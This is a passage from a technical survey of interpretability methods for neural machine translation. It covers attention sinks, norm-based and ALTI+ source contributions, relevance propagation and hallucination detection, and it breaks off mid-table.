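A method can agree with human alignments without being faithful to the model, that is, without correctly identifying what the prediction depended on. Suppose the model has written *She drew the solar*. The next word, *system*, may be so predictable from this prefix that the model would choose it even without the source word *Sonnensystem*. An attention head that attends to *Sonnensystem* would then agree with the human alignment, even though the choice of *system* didn't depend on *Sonnensystem*.

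Li and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence that their model translated as *Zheng He is a world famous navigator*. The Chinese sentence has no article, so the human alignment leaves *a* unlinked. When Li and colleagues considered only the source, their method linked *a* to the Chinese word for *navigator*. This counts as an alignment error, but it may correctly describe the model, because an English article depends on the noun that follows. When they included the target prefix, *is* had the most influence on *a*.

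AER therefore can't show which method explains the model best. Ding and colleagues themselves advise against using word alignment to benchmark attribution methods, because alignments are ambiguous, and suggest subject-verb agreement as a clearer test.

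## Why attention goes to the end-of-sentence token

Plots of a Transformer's cross-attention often have a dark stripe over the last source token, because the decoder gives most of its attention weight to the end-of-sentence token at many steps. This token is the same in every sentence and rarely has anything to do with the next word. A token that receives so much attention without supplying relevant content is called an attention sink.

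The usual explanation starts with the softmax, which makes a head's weights sum to 1 at every step, even when the source hardly helps predict the next word, as with *system* after *She drew the solar*. The head cannot be switched off, but training can produce nearly the same effect by giving one source token a value vector close to zero. Weight on that token then adds almost nothing to the decoder's vector, so the residual connection carries that vector, with its information about the target prefix, onward nearly unchanged. Researchers call this a no-operation, or no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing.

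### Weight times value vector

To check this explanation, one has to measure how much each source token adds to a head's output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, derived such a measure by reordering the attention formula. Let $u_j$ be the encoder's vector for source token $j$, and $v_j = u_j W^V + b^V$ its value vector, where $b^V$ is a learned constant. A head averages the value vectors and multiplies the result by its slice of $W^O$. Because matrix multiplication distributes over a sum, the model could just as well multiply each value vector first and add up afterwards:

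$$\Bigl(\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j\Bigr) W^O = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(u_j), \qquad f(u_j) = v_j W^O$$

Each source token now has its own term, and the length of that term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(u_j)\|$, measures the token's contribution. To measure a token's contribution in a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues summed its terms from all the heads before taking the length.

In an invented example, a head gives the end-of-sentence token a weight of 0.90 and *gezeichnet* a weight of 0.10. Their transformed vectors have lengths of 0.05 and 2.0, respectively. Multiplying weight by length gives a contribution of 0.045 for the end token and 0.20 for the word, so the word contributes over four times as much with a ninth of the weight. If the weights were swapped, *gezeichnet* would contribute 1.80. The head can therefore raise or lower the source sentence's contribution by moving weight between the word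 and the end token.

A head could in principle also produce a near-zero output from large value vectors that cancel out, but not if nearly all its weight is on one token. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, give a bound for this. Suppose the sink $s$ gets a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$, and the head's output is no longer than $\delta$. The other tokens can then cancel at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$ of the sink's contribution, so

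$$\|v_s\| \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink gets an attention weight of 0.90, no other value vector is longer than 2.0, and the output's length is at most 0.05, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than 0.28.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested their measure on six-layer German-English Transformers. They linked each target word to the source word with the largest contribution, instead of the one with the highest attention weight, and compared the links with human alignments. If the end-of-sentence token contributed most, they counted the target word as unaligned. The table gives the AER of the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

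| Heads per layer | Word aligned | Attention weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Output token | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| 4 | Input token | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| 8 | Output token | 49.3 | 43.4 |
| 8 | Input token | 38.7 | 26.3 |

The contributions agreed better with the human alignments than the attention weights did in every comparison. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to tokens such as the end-of-sentence token, which had large weights but short vectors.

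In the four-head model, the layer with the largest average contributions aligned the input token best but was useless for aligning the output token, with an AER of 83.0. Much of what the decoder takes from the source therefore seems to concern the word it has just written. Kobayashi and colleagues left the explanation for future work.

The measure doesn't account for direction, so two large contributions in opposite directions both look important even if they cancel out. It also covers only the attention sublayer, so it doesn't show whether later layers use the result.

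### Which words send attention to the final tokens

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, looked more closely at when the decoder attends to the end of the source. They trained the same kind of four-head German-English model on 1.9 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, and used 508 hand-aligned pairs. They grouped the end-of-sentence token with the final punctuation mark as "finalizing tokens" and sorted the alignment errors of the best layer into five types:

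- function or content words linked to a finalizing token
- words without a direct translation linked to a finalizing token
- the last piece of a split word linked to a finalizing token
- function words linked to the next content word
- words linked to some other wrong token

The first three types made up 60.6% of the errors for the output token and 38.7% for the input token.

In the model examined, the value vector of the end-of-sentence token was close to zero in every head. In one of five models trained from different random starting weights, the final full stop had the near-zero value vector instead. This suggests that the end-of-sentence token attracts attention because it is nearly always present, not because it marks the end of a sentence. Training apparently requires such a token, and chance determines which one is used.

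If the sink turns down the source, the words that send attention to it should depend mostly on the target prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured this dependence by adding a little random noise to the source vectors, leaving the prefix alone, and recording how much the probability of the target word varied:

$$C_S(y_t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(P_n(y_t) - \bar{P}(y_t)\bigr)^2$$

$P_n$ is the probability in the $n$th noisy run and $\bar{P}$ is the average. Adding noise to the prefix instead gives the corresponding score for the prefix. Gradients were also used to find out which earlier words mattered.

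In the main example, the reference translation addresses the *ladies and gentlemen* present and then continues, *I should like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report*. The prefix contributed heavily to *gentlemen*, and *ladies* had a high gradient score. Similarly, *by* depended on *begin*, and *for* depended on *thanking*. The model split *Burtone* into three pieces and predicted the first almost entirely from the source, but that piece then influenced the second. The words that relied on the prefix also had large attention weights on the finalizing tokens, and for words such as *gentlemen* the cross-attention output was a short vector.

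Over the whole dataset, they counted how often words of each type gave the finalizing tokens a weight above 0.5.

| Part of speech | Share of words (%) |
|---|---|
| Adpositions, such as *for* and *by* | 49.1 |
| Particles | 33.9 |
| Subordinating conjunctions | 30.7 |
| Nouns | 24.0 |
| Coordinating conjunctions | 23.8 |
| Adverbs | 17.3 |
| Proper nouns | 16.0 |
| Pronouns | 14.0 |
| Adjectives | 13.1 |
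| Verbs | 12.4 |
| Determiners | 9.4 |
| Numerals | 6.8 |
| Auxiliaries | 4.5 |

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that the decoder is more prone to attend to the end-of-sentence token when predicting function words than content words. The table only partly supports this, since determiners and auxiliaries are also function words and both are far below nouns. Their other explanation, that attention to the token depends on how far the preceding words determine the next one, fits better. After *thanking Mr Burtone*, the word *for* is nearly certain, but an auxiliary often settles the tense of a clause, which the decoder has to get from the source.

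They also set the weights of the finalizing tokens to zero and linked each target word to the source token with the highest remaining weight. This lowered the AER from 47.7 to 39.3 for the output token and from 29.8 to 23.5 for the input token, slightly better than Kobayashi and colleagues' contributions. So even when most of the weight is on a finalizing token, the highest remaining weight is often on the right word. But the AER for the output token fell by less than a fifth, although most of the errors involved finalizing tokens, which suggests that the second choice was often wrong as well.

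Masking changed the weights only after the model had finished, so it isn't an ablation and can't show how the sink affects the translation. It may even make the alignments less faithful to the model. In the example, masking could link *gentlemen* to the German *Kollegen* ("colleagues"), as an annotator might, although the layer took very little information from that word.

The near-zero value vectors are strong evidence that attention to the end token adds little in these models. The evidence that the model uses this attention to regulate its use of the source is weaker, because Ferrando and Costa-jussà didn't change the attention weights or value vectors while the model was running. The next word can still depend on the source when a cross-attention sublayer adds little, because by the fifth decoder layer the residual connection carries whatever the first four layers took from the source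 sentence, along with the target prefix.

### The residual connection's share

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, added the residual connection to the calculation. After layer normalisation, the output $y$ of a cross-attention sublayer is still a sum of vectors (apart from a constant), with one for each source token and one for the residual connection. Call these vectors $T_k$. The closer $T_k$ is to $y$, the larger its share:

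$$c_k = \frac{\max(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_k\|_1)}{\sum_m \max(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_m\|_1)}$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose the output's norm is 10, and the distances from the output are 3 for the residual connection, 7.1 for *gezeichnet* and 9.9 for the end-of-sentence token. Subtracting each distance from 10 gives 7, 2.9 and 0.1, so the shares are 70%, 29% and 1%.

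With this measure, the end-of-sentence token contributed almost nothing even where it had most of the attention weight. The AER for the output token in the fifth layer was 38.8, down from 41.4 with the earlier norm-based measure.

Ferrando and colleagues then compared the weight on the end token with the residual connection's share, using 1,000 German-English sentences. The two were strongly correlated in almost every decoder layer, especially the last ones. They take this to show that the model uses finalizing tokens to ignore the source sentence.

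The correlation between attention to the end token and the residual connection's share is partly arithmetic, because the attention weights sum to 1 and so do the shares. If the end token's value vector is near zero, moving weight to it shrinks the other source contributions, so the residual connection's share has to grow. The correlation confirms that this happens in a real model, layer by layer, but it would also appear if a head put its weight on the end token for no useful reason.

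Source tokens at the end of a sentence may also help the decoder stop. *Neural Machine Translation with Key-Value Memory-Augmented Attention* (2018) describes a training penalty based on this idea, which pushes the attention weight on the source's end-of-sentence token towards 1 when the decoder should end the translation and towards 0 at every earlier step. A model that followed this rule perfectly couldn't use the token as a sink. In ordinary Transformers, a token with a near-zero value vector can carry little of a stop signal itself, although many heads returning almost nothing at the same step could perhaps serve as one.

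### The end token in NLLB-200

The models so far were small and translated one language pair. Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, studied the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. This version has 12 encoder layers, 12 decoder layers and 16 heads per layer. They translated 1,000 English sentences into four African languages and added up the cross-attention weights over all layers, heads and steps. The table gives the percentage of the total that went to each type of source token.

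| Target language | Special tokens, mainly end-of-sentence | Language tags | Punctuation | Content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 16.5 |
| Kikuyu | 86.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
| Somali | 82.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 13.3 |
| Luo | 85.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 9.2 |

Mutisya and Mugane report that 78 to 87% of all cross-attention goes to the end-of-sentence token. The sentences averaged 22.4 source tokens, so each token would have received about 4.5% if attention were divided equally.

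Their text contradicts this table twice. It puts the share of attention on content tokens at 30 to 35%, where the table has 9 to 17%, and the share on language tags (tokens that name a language) at 40 to 45%, where the table has about 2%. The table is more believable because its rows add up to 100% and because a second test, with 200 English sentences translated into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, gave a content share of 17 to 20%, much closer to the table than to the text.

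Ferrando and Costa-jussà described the sink in cross-attention five years before Mutisya and Mugane presented it as a discovery. Ferrando and colleagues had also found similar patterns of value-vector lengths in M2M, a multilingual model for 100 languages. Mutisya and Mugane cite neither study. They add the size of the effect in a widely used model and several new target languages. They didn't measure value vectors, so their data don't show whether the end token in NLLB-200 contributes as little as it does in the smaller models.

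They also claim that the sinks in NLLB-200 depend on which token it is and not on its position, unlike in language models, where the sink is usually the first token. But the end-of-sentence token always comes last, so their data can't separate the two effects. The English language tag is also in every sentence but gets only about 2% of the attention, and they themselves attribute this difference to the end token's position.

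### Filtering out the end token

Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing the sinks before any analysis of cross-attention. Their filter sets the weights of special tokens, language tags and punctuation to zero and rescales the rest:

$$a^*_j = \frac{a_j m_j}{\sum_k a_k m_k}$$

Here $a_j$ is the weight of source token $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for a content token and 0 otherwise. If the English words *drew* and *solar* have weights of 0.08 and 0.02, and non-content tokens have the remaining 0.90, the filtered weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

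This filter is reasonable for finding out which content word a head favours, and it is close to the masking that improved alignment in the German-English model. But it discards the total attention on the content words. A head with weights of 0.72 and 0.18 on the same two words would also end up with 0.8 and 0.2. If the weight on the end token controls how much the decoder takes from the source, the filter removes that information.

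Averaging makes this worse, because Mutisya and Mugane rescale each head separately before averaging over all heads and layers. A head with 0.1% of its weight on content words therefore counts as much as one with 90%. Their filter also discards all punctuation, even though a question mark can affect the word order of the whole translation. Norm-based contributions avoid these problems because they scale each token's attention weight by the size of its value vector and keep the differences between heads.

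The paper's main evidence for the filter is a similarity score that rises from 36.7% to 70.7% under teacher forcing. The score compares the average weights with a uniform distribution, so it measures how spread out attention is. Removing the largest peak and rescaling the rest will normally raise the score, so the increase doesn't show that the filtered weights are more accurate.

Mutisya and Mugane make a similar claim about the difference between teacher forcing and free generation. With the filter, this difference grew from 8.0 to 16.9 percentage points, but it hardly changed relative to the teacher-forcing score, going from 22% to 24%. They conclude that attention is more diffuse in free generation. But free generation had the lower score, 53.8% against 70.7%, and a lower score on this measure means more concentrated attention.

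Mutisya and Mugane's claims about word order are no better supported. After filtering, Somali had the highest entropy (a measure of how spread out the attention weights are) and the strongest preference for nearby source positions. They call this a paradox and explain it by Somali word order, in which the verb comes last. They suggest that the model attends mainly to the source in order and spreads the remaining weight widely.

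The entropy figures can't be right as described. Entropy over $n$ tokens is at most $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 4.5 bits for a sentence of 22.4 tokens. The reported values range from 6.50 to 6.89 bits, and even the lowest would require about 90 source tokens. The comparison is also weak. Kikuyu, which doesn't put the verb last, came close to Somali on both measures, with 6.80 bits against 6.89 and a local preference of 537% against 546%. Turkish and Hindi, which do put the verb last, would have been a natural test, but the paper reports only the share of attention on content tokens for them.

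### Sinks in BERT and decoder-only models

The no-op idea came from work on BERT, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden words. BERT's inputs contain a separator token after each passage of text. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to this token. In one head with a recognisable job relating to nouns, words that weren't nouns attended mostly to the separator. The gradients for attention to the separator also became very small from layer 5 onward, so slightly more or less of it would barely have changed the output.

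Kobayashi and colleagues later found that the more attention BERT gave the separator, the shorter the separator's transformed vector tended to be, so each unit of attention contributed less to the output. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

In decoder-only models, the sink is usually the first token, the only one that every position can attend to. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) explains this sink the same way, as surplus weight going to a first token whose value vector is near zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies a simple task in which a single attention layer must act only when a trigger is present. It proves that any softmax model with error close to zero must put nearly all its weight on a fixed sink at every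 position without the trigger. With ReLU attention, whose weights needn't sum to 1, a model can solve the task without a sink. The proof covers only one layer and one artificial task, but it supports the idea that sinks are needed because softmax weights must sum to 1.

An experiment with causal models also bears on the dispute over whether a token attracts attention because of its position or its identity. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) replaced one token in a text with an end-of-sentence token at various places. In ordinary models, this token became the strongest sink in 88 to 95% of the tests. Without it, the first token was the expected sink. Both identity and position therefore matter in those models. Inserting an end-of-sentence token in the middle of the source would be an easy way to run the same test on NLLB-200.

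Not all sinks fit the no-op account. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes a constructed two-layer model in which the sink's value vector is large. Tokens that attend to the sink all receive the same mark from it, and the second layer uses this mark to select them. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that models for text, audio and video did worse after researchers suppressed the part of the key vectors that attracts attention to the sink. The paper takes this as a sign that sinks carry useful information, but the no-op account predicts the same damage, because the weight removed from the sink must go to other tokens, which have larger value vectors.

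The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites short value vectors in BERT, vision models and language models as support for the no-op theory, but notes that nobody has explained well how training makes them short.

*Scaling Laws of Decoder-Only Models on the Multilingual Machine Translation Task* (2024) reports that decoder-only models translated worse when the prompt lacked an end-of-sentence token before the source. In training, that token separated sentence pairs, so nearly every source sentence came after one. The researchers concluded that the models had learned to treat the token as a signal to start translating. Its absence could also have deprived the attention heads of their usual sink, but the researchers didn't examine the attention weights.

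### Encoder attention to the end of the sentence

Raganato and Tiedemann saw many encoder heads attend to the end of the sentence too. The cross-attention results don't establish that this is the same no-op, because every encoder layer computes its own value vectors with its own matrices. The end token can therefore have a near-zero value vector in cross-attention and a long one in the encoder. None of the translation studies above measured its value vectors in the encoder. BERT is the closest comparison, since its tokens can also attend in both directions, but it was trained on a different task.

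The other possibility is that the end token's position gathers information about the sentence in one layer, and heads in the next layer broadcast it to all the words. The fixed-attention experiments fit either account. Raganato and colleagues lost no translation quality when they replaced the last learned encoder head with one that always attends to the final token. This shows that such a head can replace a learned one, but not whether it contributes anything.

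Fesser and colleagues separated the two functions in vision Transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat these as tokens. They found sinks of both kinds in the same model. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth as long as usual. In deeper layers, many had value vectors of ordinary length and gave all the patches nearly the same update. To test what each kind did, they changed the sinks' value vectors, or the attention to the sinks, and measured the effect on the patches' final vectors.

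The same interventions would work in a translation encoder. Based on the vision results, one would expect the following:

| Change to the end token in one encoder head | If the head performs a no-op | If the head broadcasts |
|---|---|---|
| Set its value vector to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use its value vector from another sentence | Little effect | Depends on what the head broadcasts |
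| Give it the value vector of an ordinary word | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove the attention to it | Large effect | Large effect |

Researchers can test whether attention to the end-of-sentence token is a no-op by setting the token's value vector to zero. Removing the attention does damage whether or not it is a no-op, so that experiment can't distinguish the two cases. To find out whether the translation depends on the head, researchers would also need to measure the change in the decoder's word probabilities. They could run the same tests on cross-attention, where the evidence for a no-op is still limited to vector lengths and correlations.

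In the vision models, replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with one from the same sink in another image had much less effect than replacing it with an ordinary patch's vector, so the tested heads mostly added the same thing to every image. A translation encoder might be different, because the end token's position reveals the sentence's length. If a head broadcasts length, swapping in a value vector from another sentence of the same length should do little harm, while one from a much longer sentence should do more.

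## How much a word choice depends on the source and on the translation so far

No single cross-attention sublayer shows how much a word choice depends on the source, because the residual connection also carries source information from earlier layers. To compare the influence of the source with that of the translation so far, researchers have to trace both through the whole network. Relevance propagation and a newer method, ALTI+, do this and give each input token a share of the prediction, with the shares summing to 1.

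### Relevance propagation with a fixed total

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation to the whole Transformer. As in the earlier work on attention heads, they traced the score of the model's top choice backwards, but this time all the way to the input tokens. A conservation rule keeps the total constant on the way:

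$$\sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. Leaving out constant terms, the rule for dividing relevance in an ordinary layer is

$$R_i^{(l)} = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j^{(l+1)}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is the amount that input $i$ adds to neuron $j$, and the plus sign means that negative amounts count as zero. Suppose three inputs add 6, 2 and −4 to a neuron. Dividing in proportion to the total of 4 would give shares of 1.5, 0.5 and −1. With the rule above, the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0, so they can pass for percentages. For the softmax and layer normalisation, which aren't simple sums, the method uses a linear approximation.

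In each decoder layer, part of the relevance goes through cross-attention to the encoder's output vectors, and the rest continues down towards the target prefix. The method then traces the encoder's part back to the source tokens. Adding up the shares on each side gives

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

for every step $t$. At the first step the source share is 1 by definition, since there is no prefix yet.

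The conservation rule makes the shares sum to 1, but other ways of dividing relevance also do this and would give different shares. Voita and colleagues tried giving negative contributions the same weight as positive ones, but rejected this because the resulting plots didn't look reasonable. Their version gives no relevance to a word that counts against the predicted token, although such a word may have affected the choice. Changes in the source share between conditions are therefore more informative than its exact value.

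### From the first word to the last

Voita and colleagues trained base Transformers on random subsets of an English-French dataset, from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged each measurement over 1,000 pairs with matching lengths, for example 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens in every pair, so that positions were comparable across sentences.

The source's share of influence on each word choice fell steadily as the translation got longer, and it dropped sharply at the final end-of-sentence token. The researchers suggest that with a longer prefix, the model is less uncertain about which source tokens to use and has to do more to keep the sentence fluent. The drop at the end is consistent with the attention experiments of Moradi and colleagues, whose recurrent model usually still ended the sentence when they altered its attention to the source.

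They also measured how widely the model spread the source share over the source tokens. The spread grew until about two thirds of the translation was complete and then shrank, but it was very wide again for the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token. The model apparently draws on the whole source when it decides to end a sentence, even though the source matters less overall at that point. The prefix share also became more spread out as the prefix grew. They take this as evidence that the model uses long contexts, but a longer prefix also has more tokens to spread the share over.

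The end-of-sentence token had the most influence of any source token, followed by the two tokens before it. This seems to contradict researchers' finding that its value vectors in cross-attention are near zero. One possible explanation is that the token contributes through the encoder, where other positions can take information from it. Another is that this version of relevance propagation also passes relevance through the softmax, so a token can receive relevance for changing the attention weights even if its value vector adds nothing. Voita and colleagues suggest that the last tokens help the model keep track of the distance to the end or the tone of the sentence, but they didn't test this.

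Models trained on more data had higher source shares and concentrated them on fewer source tokens. This held for reference translations and for the models' own translations. Because the subsets came from one dataset and the models had the same design, the amount of data is the most likely cause.

### Prefixes that don't belong to the source

The source share was also higher when the model continued its own translations than when it continued human references. Beam search translations tend to have simpler grammar, fewer rare words and less reordering, which may make the relevant source words easier to find.

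To see what happens when source and prefix conflict, Voita and colleagues gave the model fluent prefixes taken from translations of other sentences. The source share fell sharply at every position, even when the unrelated prefix was a single token. The model mostly continued the prefix instead of returning to translating the source.

Wang and Sennrich (2020) had linked this kind of failure to exposure bias, the mismatch between teacher forcing and free generation. They found that minimum risk training reduced such failures. With this method, the model generates several candidate translations of each training sentence, and training makes the better ones more probable, so the model also learns from its own prefixes.

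Minimum risk training raised the source share for both the model's own prefixes and unrelated ones, as expected if exposure bias makes a model rely too much on the prefix. With unrelated prefixes, the model trained this way had the highest source share of all those compared. Replacing 10% of the target tokens with random ones during training also raised the share, while replacing 10% of the source tokens lowered it when the prefix was unrelated.

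These comparisons are stronger evidence than a correlation because Voita and colleagues changed the training method and measured the result. But they don't isolate exposure bias. Random target tokens also make the prefix less reliable, so a model trained with them may learn to use it less, whether or not it is trained on its own mistakes. Random source tokens have the opposite effect, which fits this simpler explanation.

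### What a model learns first

The source share also changed during training, first falling, then rising, and then staying nearly constant. After about 20,000 training batches, the shares of the individual tokens were already close to their final values.

*Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2021) compared these changes with the translations that models produced at different points in training. The source share showed the same fall and rise for English-Russian and English-German. The translations suggest that the models first learned which words and phrases are common in the target language, then how to translate words, and finally how to reorder them.

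For the first 500 updates, the English-Russian model produced only the ten most frequent Russian tokens, and then it moved on to longer common phrases. Voita and colleagues scored the output with simple language models, which estimate how likely each word is from the one to four words before it. The scores soon rose far above those of human translations, so the output consisted of unusually common word sequences. Between 1,000 and 2,000 updates, the output scored better on pairs of words than on sequences of five, so short pieces were fluent but didn't fit together well.

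*Neural Machine Translation Inside Out*, a talk about this research, shows how the German translation of an English sentence about six months of construction works changes during training. The model first repeats a common token, then combines stock phrases, and only later produces words related to the source. These early changes happen while the source share falls, and translation quality improves quickly while the share rises again.

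After 20,000 updates, a quarter of the planned training, the BLEU score was already good. It rose by only 0.4 points between 40,000 and 80,000 updates, but word order kept changing. Voita and colleagues aligned the words of each source sentence with the model's translation and measured how far the two word orders differed. One of their measures, the Kendall tau distance, is the number of swaps of neighbouring words needed to turn one order into the other, divided by the maximum possible number.

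If the German sentence *Sie hat das Sonnensystem gezeichnet* is translated in the same order, as *She has the solar system drawn*, the distance is 0. In *She has drawn the solar system*, the word for *gezeichnet* has moved ahead of those for *das* and *Sonnensystem*. That takes two swaps out of a possible ten for five words, so the distance is 0.2.

Early in training, translations followed the source word order closely. Later in training, they reordered more words, even after BLEU had stopped improving. For example, the English phrase *axis configuration* needed a different order in Russian. An early version of the model left out the translation of *configuration*, apparently because it had not yet learned the reordering. This is some evidence that omissions can come from difficulty with word order.

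An LSTM and a decoder-only Transformer went through the same stages. The decoder-only model translated nearly as well as the encoder-decoder, with BLEU scores of 34.16 against 35.93 for English-Russian and 26.76 against 28.18 for English-German. But its reordering was much simpler, close to that of the weaker LSTM. Voita and colleagues suggest that complex reordering is easier to learn with an encoder that can use both earlier and later words, though the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this feature.

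The researchers also used the changes in word order that appear late in training. Some translation models predict all target words at once, which is faster but makes it hard to coordinate the words. These models usually learn from another model's translations because they are simpler than human ones. When the researchers took these translations from a model trained for 40,000 updates instead of 200,000, the new model gained 1.1 BLEU points. The earlier translations were almost as good but had simpler word order, which is probably why they were easier to learn from.

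The three stages overlap. The evidence for them comes from the models' translations, and a model may contain information about reordering before its translations show it. The stages' agreement with the source shares is still useful because the shares, unlike the word-order measurements, come from inside the network.

### ALTI+ step by step

Relevance propagation takes a lot of computation, and Voita and colleagues reported only averages over many sentences. Ferrando and colleagues developed ALTI+ to measure how much a single prediction depends on the source and how much on the prefix. ALTI+ builds on their method for a single sublayer, which gives each input a share based on how close its transformed vector is to the sublayer's output.

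In the encoder, these shares form a matrix for each layer. Row $i$ contains the shares that the output at position $i$ takes from all the positions in the layer below, and each row sums to 1. Multiplying the matrices gives the shares of the original source tokens in the encoder's output:

$$C^{\text{enc}} = C^{L} C^{L-1} \cdots C^{1}$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, and in each of two layers a position takes 0.8 from itself and 0.2 from the other. The first token then contributes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the output at the first position. The first product counts information that stays in place, and the second counts information that moves to the other position and comes back. The remaining 0.32 comes from the second token. The same calculation on whole encoders produced the estimates of 41% and 47% for how much of an output vector comes from its own token.

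ALTI+ needs an extra step for a decoder layer because the layer combines two kinds of input. Part of the cross-attention sublayer's output comes from the encoder's vectors, and the rest comes from the residual connection, which carries the output of self-attention. That output is itself a mixture of prefix positions, so ALTI+ multiplies the residual connection's share by each position's share in self-attention. For example, if the residual connection contributes 0.4, and self-attention takes 0.7 from the current position and 0.3 from the previous one, these positions contribute 0.28 and 0.12 to the layer's output.

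Let $S^l$ contain the shares that decoder layer $l$ takes from the encoder's vectors, and $P^l$ the shares it takes from prefix positions in the layer below. The source shares after each layer are then

$$R^1 = S^1 C^{\text{enc}}, \qquad R^l = S^l C^{\text{enc}} + P^l R^{l-1}$$

The first term of $R^l$ is what the layer takes directly from the source. The second is source information that lower layers have already put into the decoder's vectors.

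Suppose a decoder has two layers, and each takes 0.6 from the source and 0.4 from the prefix positions. After the first layer, the source share is 0.6. The second layer takes another 0.6 directly. The 0.4 that it takes from the prefix positions is already 60% source information, so the final share is

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

If the prefix keeps a share of 0.4 at each of two layers, its final share is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Small contributions from the source also add up. If the source contributes only 0.1 at each of six layers, its final share is $1 - 0.9^6$, or about 0.47. Looking at a single cross-attention layer can therefore greatly understate the source's influence.

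A high prefix share means that the prediction depended strongly on the words already written, but the translation as a whole may still depend strongly on the source. For example, if the model wrote *She drew* because of the source, and *drew* then helps it predict the next word, ALTI+ counts the influence of *drew* as prefix influence.

ALTI+ stops at the decoder's last vector, before the output layer and its softmax, so it gives the same shares for every candidate word. If *drew* and *has* are both likely after *She*, it can't show which source word makes one more likely than the other. Gradients can show this, as can relevance propagation that starts from the chosen candidate's score. ALTI+ also leaves out the decoder's feed-forward sublayers and treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't count a token's influence on those weights.

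### Making a model hallucinate

A hallucination in translation is output that is partly or entirely unrelated to the source, though it may be fluent. For example, a model might translate a sentence about a marvellous view as a remark about friendly and helpful staff. If the model made little use of the source, the source share should be low.

Ferrando and colleagues tested this by causing hallucinations in a small German-English Transformer. They inserted the token for an unknown word into the target prefix and let the model continue. They counted the result as a hallucination if the normal translation scored at least 20 BLEU and the disturbed one no more than 3. The first condition excludes sentences the model couldn't translate anyway. ALTI+ showed that the model largely ignored the source tokens during these hallucinations.

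This agrees with the drop in source share measured by relevance propagation for unrelated prefixes. But in both experiments the researchers disturbed the prefix, which could lower the source share by itself. A fairer test would compare the hallucinations with sentences that the model translated correctly despite receiving the same unknown-word token.

### Into Zulu and Xhosa

Ferrando and colleagues also applied ALTI+ to the 418-million-parameter version of the multilingual model M2M. They compared translation between English and French or Spanish, with over 100 million sentence pairs, to translation between English and Zulu or Xhosa, with under 1 million.

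The source share was much lower when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, but it was not unusually low in the opposite direction. Ferrando and colleagues hypothesise that a prefix in a language with little training data acts like a disturbed prefix and makes hallucination more likely. English is common in the training data, so with an English prefix the model would be less likely to stop using the source. They note that this needs further research.

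Other explanations are possible. Zulu and Xhosa words can be long, so the tokeniser may split them into many pieces, and the later pieces of a word often depend on the earlier ones, as they did for the name *Burtone* in the German-English model. Measuring the source share only for the first piece of each word would be one way to separate the explanations. Another would be to have people check whether sentences with especially low source shares contain more hallucinations.

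### Detecting natural hallucinations

Hallucinations that researchers provoke may differ from those that occur in normal use. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, tested ALTI+ on natural ones, using a dataset of 3,415 German-English translations by a base Transformer. An earlier project had selected these from 1.8 million because at least one of ten methods flagged them as suspicious. Professional translators had annotated them. The dataset contains 323 hallucinations and 1,044 translations with less serious errors, and the rest are correct.

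In fully detached hallucinations, none of the content comes from the source. Strongly detached ones contain a large part that the source doesn't support, and oscillatory ones repeat words or phrases by mistake.

For each translation, Dale and colleagues averaged the source share over all target tokens and treated a low average as a sign of hallucination. They compared this with the average log-probability of the tokens, which also comes from the translation model itself, and with several external models:

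- COMET-QE estimates translation quality without a reference.
- LASER and LaBSE measure how similar the source and the translation are in meaning.
- XNLI estimates whether the source and the translation each imply the other.

In the table, AUC is the percentage chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't a hallucination, so guessing would score 50. Precision is the percentage of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector catches 90% of all hallucinations.

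| Detector | AUC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached | AUC, all hallucinations | Precision, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 98.5 | 70.3 | 91.7 | 25.9 |
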